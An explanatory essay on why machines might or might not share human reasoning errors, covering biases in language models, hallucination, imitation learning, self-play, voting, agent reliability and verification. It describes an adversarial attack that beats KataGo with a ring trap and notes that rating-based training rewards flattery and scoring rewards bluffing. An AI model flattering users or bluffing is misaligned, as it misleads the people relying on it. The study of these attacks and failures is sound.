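A machine that selects among its active contents much as people do might also make similar mistakes. The mathematician Alan Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, argued that any intelligent machine must make some mistakes. Logicians had proved that for certain logical systems no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none. Turing answered the objection that a mathematician would keep looking for new methods and eventually decide. He replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and that people forgive them for it. He asked for the same "fair play" for machines, and concluded that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent".

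He added that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. They also don't determine how many mistakes it would make, or what kind. A machine could get one problem in a million wrong where people get one in ten wrong. Whether it would err as often as people, or in the same ways, depends on where human errors come from. Some come from limits that every finite mind has, some come from human evolution, and some could reach a machine through the human writing it learns from.

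### Why limited minds take shortcuts

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people have too little time, knowledge and computing power to compare every option. They often take the first one that is good enough. Someone who viewed all 500 flats for sale in a city before choosing one would find that other buyers had taken the best ones. A machine could view the listings faster, but for a hard enough problem it would also have to stop before it had considered every option.

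Simon's account makes shortcuts sound like a compromise. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that a simple rule that ignores some of the available information can predict better than one that uses it all. Their argument relies on a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise

Bias is error that goes in the same direction each time, as when a scale always reads a kilogram too high. Variance is how much a rule's predictions change depending on which small sample it was learned from. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict.

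Suppose a baker has just opened a shop and wants to forecast Friday's sales. Customers will buy an average of 110 loaves on Fridays and 100 on each of the other four weekdays, but the baker doesn't know this. Each day's sales have a variance of 400, so they typically differ from that day's average by about 20 loaves. The baker could average only past Fridays or all past weekdays. Averaging all weekdays gives 102 in the long run, a bias of eight loaves, but uses five times as many observations.

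| Weeks of sales | Rule | Bias squared | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fridays only | 0 | 400/2 = 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | All weekdays | 64 | 400/10 = 40 | 400 | 504 |
| 20 | Fridays only | 0 | 400/20 = 20 | 400 | 420 |
| 20 | All weekdays | 64 | 400/100 = 4 | 400 | 468 |

After two weeks, the biased rule makes the better forecast. The two rules tie after five weeks, and after that the unbiased rule forecasts better.

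This is a good reason to expect any mind, including an engineered one, to use shortcuts. But the example also shows that the best shortcut depends on how much data the mind has. A machine that has read trillions of words and a person who has lived for 30 years have different limits, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same biases.

### Errors that come from human evolution

Sotala argues that a digital mind could avoid most human biases, either because nobody built them in or because it could rewrite the rules that cause them. One such bias is answering an easier question than the one asked. People asked to estimate a company's growth over the next five years tend to answer from how fast it has grown so far. The shortcut often works, but it ignores reasons growth might slow unless people deliberately think about them. A machine could check for such reasons every time.

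Sotala also cites a finding that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to some biases, including overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. This suggests that limited computing power is part of the cause of these biases, and a machine can have more computing power. The evidence is indirect, though, because people who score well on intelligence tests may also have had more practice with statistics and formal reasoning.

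Other human errors may have been useful to our ancestors. People may overestimate their chances of success because confidence helps them win allies, and they may invent respectable reasons for an opinion they already hold because this protects their standing in a group. A machine has no such evolutionary history, but its developers can create similar incentives. If they train a model to give answers that users rate highly, and users prefer to hear that they are right, the training rewards flattery.

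Sotala's argument is strongest for faults that engineers can identify, but nobody can yet identify which weights make a language model overconfident. Extra computing also helps only if the machine uses it on the right question. For example, a machine that kept checking its growth forecast against the same past sales would keep repeating the error.

### Human biases in language models

Language models might acquire human errors more directly, since they learn from what people write. Researchers have tested this with puzzles from psychology. One example is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since cats also need water and are not flowers. People accept such invalid arguments more often when they believe the conclusion. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported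 in 2022 that large language models showed the same tendency.

Some of these biases faded quickly. If a cup and saucer cost $22 together and the cup costs $20 more than the saucer, many people say the saucer costs $2, but it costs $1. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that earlier language models often gave the tempting wrong answer to such puzzles, while the ChatGPT models of the time mostly gave the right one. Better training largely removed the error, so learning from human text had not made it permanent.

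Results for moral advice are less encouraging. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. When a moral rule conflicted with the balance of harms and benefits, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. This bias is also common in people, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

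In a further study with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" regardless of how the researchers phrased the question. Such a model might contradict itself by answering "no" to both "Should I keep my promise?" and "Should I break my promise?" People did not share this bias, and their answers were much more stable when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in this way. According to PsyPost, the models showed both biases again on everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

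These results suggest that a model trained on human text can exaggerate some human errors, lose others and acquire new ones. Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this later training was the likely source of both biases. If so, developers caused the biases and can change the training that produced them. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 as the models tested. All are now at least two years old, so the study cannot show how biased current models are. The preference for "no" was not inevitable even then, since GPT-4o was an exception.

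### Why models guess

Language models also confidently state falsehoods, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

It is tempting to blame errors in the training text, and these do contribute. But Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text, would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the data were true. They compare writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. One can use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

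error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − *V*/*E* − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces a false statement when it writes freely. *V*/*E* is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. For a birthday, this is about 2/364, since the correct date and "I don't know" both count as valid. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data at the judge's cut-off, and ordinary training tends to make it small. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements will therefore produce errors in nearly 20% of what it writes.

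A model can only guess a birthday it has not seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. To estimate how often a model has to guess, Kalai and colleagues adapt a method that Turing devised. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the data.

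Hallucination is avoidable despite this result. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood, though it would be a poor model of how people write. Developers could also teach a model to admit ignorance in the later stages of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

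Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that responds "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 70 on average. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.5, the penalty is one point, so each of the 40 guesses loses half a point on average, and the guessing model's average score falls to 40.

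Students also bluff when an exam has no penalty for wrong answers. People and machines share this error because they face the same incentive, not because the machine has copied a brain. The explanation is convincing up to a point, but most of its authors worked at OpenAI, and a company can penalise bluffing in its own training without waiting for public tests to change.

One definition of hallucination would count a machine's discoveries as errors. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as any statement in the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something not in Wikipedia, even a new and correct theorem. The 2025 version avoids this by separating valid statements from false ones. Neither version shows that a model is limited to what its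 sources contain.

### How a learner can beat its teachers

A model that learns only by imitation can even outperform everyone it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on games from the online chess site Lichess. The networks learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained three networks, each on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. When each network played the move to which it gave the highest probability, the two trained on weaker players reached a rating of about 1,500, clearly better than any player in their data.

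Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. Only 10% of players make each mistake, so a network that always plays the most common move will always find the best one, while a network that copies the players' frequencies will find it only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a network that copies the frequencies cannot beat its best teacher, so the improvement depends on favouring the most likely moves.

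In the experiment, this raised the weakest network's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points for an average move. In a few positions the gain was over five points, and avoiding a blunder there can decide a game.

Favouring the most likely answer removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it makes the mistakes that most people share more frequent. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, the network that copies them still finds the best move 40% of the time, while the network that always picks the most common move makes that mistake every time.

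The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, leaving less scattered error to remove. Their data fit this explanation, but they could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, which excluded most of the middle of the game. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence of new ideas that no human expert could have.

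In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate simulated experts on an invented world, whose facts it could not have known beforehand. Each expert knew some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the network answered over 80% of questions correctly. Real people's false beliefs are rarely so random, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions.

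A model can still overcome a shared misconception if the people who know the truth write more about it. Suppose 100 members of the public each state the same mistaken belief about the law once, while ten lawyers each write 20 articles that state the law correctly. The lawyers produce two thirds of the statements, so the most common statement is the true one. In the simulations, this worked well when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It would fail on a subject where misinformed people write the most.

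A model can also combine facts that no single teacher knew together. If one person writes that a poet was born in a certain town, and another writes that a certain river runs through that town, a model may name the river in the poet's birthplace. Averaging could not produce this answer, because nobody in the data gave it. But the answer still depends on both people being right, so this method cannot correct an error that everyone makes.

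### Learning without human examples

One way to avoid copying human errors is to train without human examples. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, had first learned from records of human Go games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. For each position, its network generated candidate moves and an estimate of who would win. The program then searched through sequences of moves that could follow, which usually found better moves than the network alone. After each game the program played against itself, training adjusted the network to match the search's results and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

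After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many sequences of moves that people had worked out over centuries, and later came to favor some that people had not played. It could not have inherited a human misconception about Go, because it did not learn from human games.

The method works because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. On questions without such a check, a model that learned by arguing with itself could become more confident without becoming more accurate. AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, only late in its training, so a program that learns alone can become very strong while still lacking something simple.

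### Errors that people do not make

Some machine errors seem strange to people because the machine receives its input in a different form. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. Few people who can read would make this mistake, but the model receives words in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word in a chain of thought, correctly counted one D.

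A more serious example comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary, but it won over 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play better than any person.

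The adversary wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but fails to detect the danger. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that KataGo still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after it has irreversibly lost. An amateur can learn to spot this trap after a short explanation. Human experts have also used the strategy to beat KataGo and other top programs.

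*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of fixing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun training it on positions from the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but the researchers retrained the adversary until it could beat these networks too. One new version won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, the newest they tested, even when that network searched very deeply. Another used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

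The researchers next trained KataGo and its adversaries in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo practised against improving opponents. The final version of KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as KataGo, won 81% of its games against it at a moderate depth of search. People would see the new attack as a minor variation on the old one. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular examples of the trap without learning the general idea.

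Finally, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a different kind of network, a transformer, and the ring attack beat it as well. They therefore suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that plays only against itself may never face the positions that would expose its weaknesses. This is plausible but unproven, since they did not train a comparable program without self-play. Their defences made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched deeply, so a better fix may be possible.

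AlphaGo Zero's method therefore removes human teachers' mistakes but may create blind spots that no human player has. Checking its answers with a second machine would not necessarily reveal them. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring attack also worked against five other top Go programs, so those programs could all have agreed on a wrong answer.

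## Whether reliable reasoning can be built from unreliable parts

A blind spot like KataGo's causes the same mistake whenever the same kind of position arises. Other mistakes are occasional slips, which do the most damage in long tasks because there are more chances to make one. If a reasoner gets each step right 99.9% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of a correct result is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, after 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 steps. To have a 95% chance of a correct result after a million steps, the reasoner could make only one mistake in about 20 million steps.

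In a mind made of a million fallible programs, errors add up only if nothing catches them. Having a million ways to go wrong therefore doesn't by itself support the popular argument.

### Redundancy

The mathematician John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied networks of simple logic units that each give the wrong output with some fixed probability. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarize his finding that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error towards zero.

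One method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal, and treats the majority as the true value. At intervals, further units each take three wires from the bundle and pass on whatever most of them carry, which brings stray wires back into line. These units can fail too. If each wire is independently wrong with probability *p*, and a unit fails with probability ε, the chance that its output is wrong is

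*p*′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three wires are wrong. Suppose 10% of the wires are wrong and the units fail 1% of the time. After one round 3.7% of the wires are wrong, after two rounds 1.4%, and the share then settles at about 1%. At that level, a wide enough bundle will almost never have a wrong majority. But if the units fail 20% of the time, the share of wrong wires rises to 22%, then 27%, and eventually to half, at which point the bundle carries no information. This arrangement works only if the units fail less than one time in six.

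Warren McCulloch, who helped develop the first mathematical models of neurons, recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because, to get acceptable reliability, von Neumann had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. His work therefore did not explain how brains compute reliably, but it does suggest another reason for them to be parallel. Gács (1986) writes that reliable computation with unreliable components "must use massive parallelism", because stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. Some of the brain's parallel activity may therefore compensate for noisy cells, and a machine with more reliable parts would need less of it.

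### Voting and shared mistakes

The same principle applies to whole answers. If three independent voters are each right 90% of the time, a majority of them will be right 97.2% of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1).

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

A majority vote on a yes-or-no question tends to be more accurate than a single voter when each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. Voting also helps less when voters share mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions. Half of those are questions all three get wrong because they learned the same misconception, and their other errors are independent. Their majority is then right about 94% of the time, and adding more voters with that misconception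 could not raise it above 95%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their designs differed. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

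Random choice is too low a baseline for judging how often models' wrong answers match, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some answers marked wrong may also be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 chose the same answer to each of six others, partly because the test was flawed. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which may explain some of the agreement among the best models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, which estimates from other models how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Whatever causes the agreement, five models that give the same answer are weaker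 evidence than five independent voters would be.

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve a very long version of the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves with *D* disks, or 1,048,575 with 20. In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost never with many more.

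The new system, called MAKER, makes a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system collects replies until one has *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative (the worst case), the system picks the right move with probability

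1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The researchers required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason at length before answering. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

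It also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 word pieces were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones about once in a thousand. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when the researchers counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies made shared mistakes rarer, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

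The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by about 2.1. But the method depends on small steps, because two votes count as the same only if they match exactly. If each request covered 10,000 moves at the same accuracy per move, only one reply in 22,000 would be free of mistakes, and solving the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much. Even with one move per request, the system needed over three million replies for a puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long procedure reliably.

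They achieved that aim, but open problems lack several features that made it possible. The researchers put the strategy in every request, so the model never had to find one. Each position also had one correct next move, which made the votes easy to compare. Two chemists designing a drug may propose different good next steps, and neither can say how many steps remain. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one, and on a hard problem most attempts may miss the right idea. If the strategy were wrong, voting would only make the models follow it more reliably. Meyerson and colleagues have started to test a version in which models also vote on how to divide a problem. It gave promising results on multiplying long numbers, which people already know how to do.

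The puzzle is also stricter than most real work, because a single wrong move counts as failure. A programmer, for example, can usually find and fix a mistake later.

### How failure grows with the length of a task

Most AI agents carry out a task in one long attempt, without a vote at every step. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long each test task takes a skilled person, then uses an agent's results to calculate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

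The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. Under a constant hazard, success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

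The later Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. People depart from the model too. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would let them complete only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which understates the misfit.)

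One explanation is that the hazard falls during a task, perhaps because an agent that gets through the first hour has probably understood what to do. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this after a reanalysis of METR's data used a more flexible curve:

*S*(*t*) = e<sup>−(*t*/λ)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

In this formula λ sets the timescale and *k*, which is unrelated to the lead in votes, sets how the hazard changes. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the predicted ratio between the two horizons is 0.15, still well above the 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord was puzzled that this model's estimated *k* was similar to those of other models, and thought noise might be the reason.

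A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce a low ratio. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the others. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, so the ratio is 0.22, even though the hazard stays constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that METR's curves cannot distinguish between these explanations. With the type of curve METR uses, a ratio below a quarter is compatible with a hazard that rises, falls or stays constant during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task. If it rises, the second hour of a task is riskier than the first, so agents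 will succeed on both attempts at a one-hour task more often than on a single attempt at a two-hour task.

In METR's published data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls for any model. In the older set of results, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for the five most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method assumes that a two-hour task is like a longer version of a one-hour task, an assumption that cannot be tested with these data. The low ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore good evidence against one constant hazard for all tasks, but not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

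The shape of the curve matters most for work that has to be highly reliable. If an agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant hazard implies it can complete four-minute tasks 99% of the time. With *k* at 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 15 seconds.

### Whether long reasoning scatters errors

Voting could help these agents more if their mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and calculated how much of its error came from variance. On science questions, general knowledge and software repair, that share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took.

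Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. A forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly allowed for difficulty by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. This comparison does not show that length causes scatter, because a model may reason longer when it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, most models' errors became slightly less scattered.

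Larger models made fewer errors. As models grew, their remaining errors became less scattered on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that scatter can make up nearly all of a model's error even when the total is tiny, so its share is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained towards the wrong target could fail in the same way every time.

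Scattered errors are easier to correct. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.12, for a total error of 0.16. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the total to 0.07, and averaging twelve cuts the total to 0.05. Averaging more answers cannot bring the total below 0.04, because it does not affect bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging up to 32 answers from one model. The method is much less practical for actions, since an agent that has deleted a customer's files cannot go back and try that step again.

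An agent's own mistakes can also mislead it later. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a long running sum and gave them the plan and all the numbers they needed. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier steps, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes in later steps. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the problem. MAKER avoids it by showing only the current position and the last move in each request.

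### Checking the answer

An independent check can catch mistakes that survive a vote because most of the voters make them. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check a proof written in a formal language by applying fixed rules to every step. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. A vote among its attempts might well pick a wrong proof, but with a proof assistant the model needs to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in 500 is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%. The check also stops errors from building up, since the model can correct a faulty step before continuing. The remaining risk is that someone has translated the theorem into the formal language incorrectly, so that the program approves a valid proof of the wrong statement.

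Most checks are less reliable. Software tests, for example, can miss a fault that appears only with unusual data. Even a small rate of false approval matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are right, and a checker accepts all the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepts, 99 out of 199, will be wrong.

When answers are hard to check, developers often use another language model as a judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when they got the question wrong themselves. Human judges would have the same difficulty with a machine that understood a subject better than they did. In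 fields such as economic policy, people might not be able to tell who was right even after seeing the results.

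## Where machines have passed human performance

Machines have made their clearest gains where results are easy to check. Programs have outplayed the best people at chess and Go for years, apart from blind spots such as the ring attack on KataGo. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within the students' time limit. That was a gold-medal score, though a few students solved all six. Two months later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams of three, while the best team solved 11. The system and the teams had the same five hours, and the organisers' software judged all their answers. However, a company can run many attempts at once, so an equal time limit doesn't ensure equal computing.

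FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers a computer can check. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the original 50. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026. The article also reports that Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But if Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, correcting them would explain less than half of the rise.

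Tier 4 has no comparable human score. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and students four and a half hours to solve 23 easier FrontierMath problems, and the average team solved 19%. Specialists with more time would do much better in their own fields, so Astra has more clearly surpassed mathematicians in breadth than in depth.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, is better evidence of depth. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To make sure the code proved the right statement,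 they compared its theorem with a version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the proof.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody has measured what either could have done without the other. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) adds that the proof still lacks a complete human explanation. Anthropic has since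 used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*. For now, people know the proof is correct without fully knowing why, though Deutsch would expect them to understand it eventually.

Machines can also improve software that experts have written. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks (EconoTimes, *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions*, 2026). It started with working programs, had up to 12 hours to change them, and was then evaluated on hidden tests. The comparison doesn't show what the experts could have done with another 12 hours.

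### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The test consists of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. People can solve every game. The score depends on both the levels a system completes and how few actions it needs compared with people, so it is not the percentage of games solved. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%.

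In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each position and carries out its moves. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score comes from a harness that let Astra use features OpenAI had designed to control which text the model keeps in view during a game. These features matter because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game can produce a lot. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software made for it.

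### Research, office work and physical work

Machines do worse at research in which nobody has defined what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and the human baseline was demanding because the agents had to satisfy specialists on their own subject. Those specialists also had their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach.

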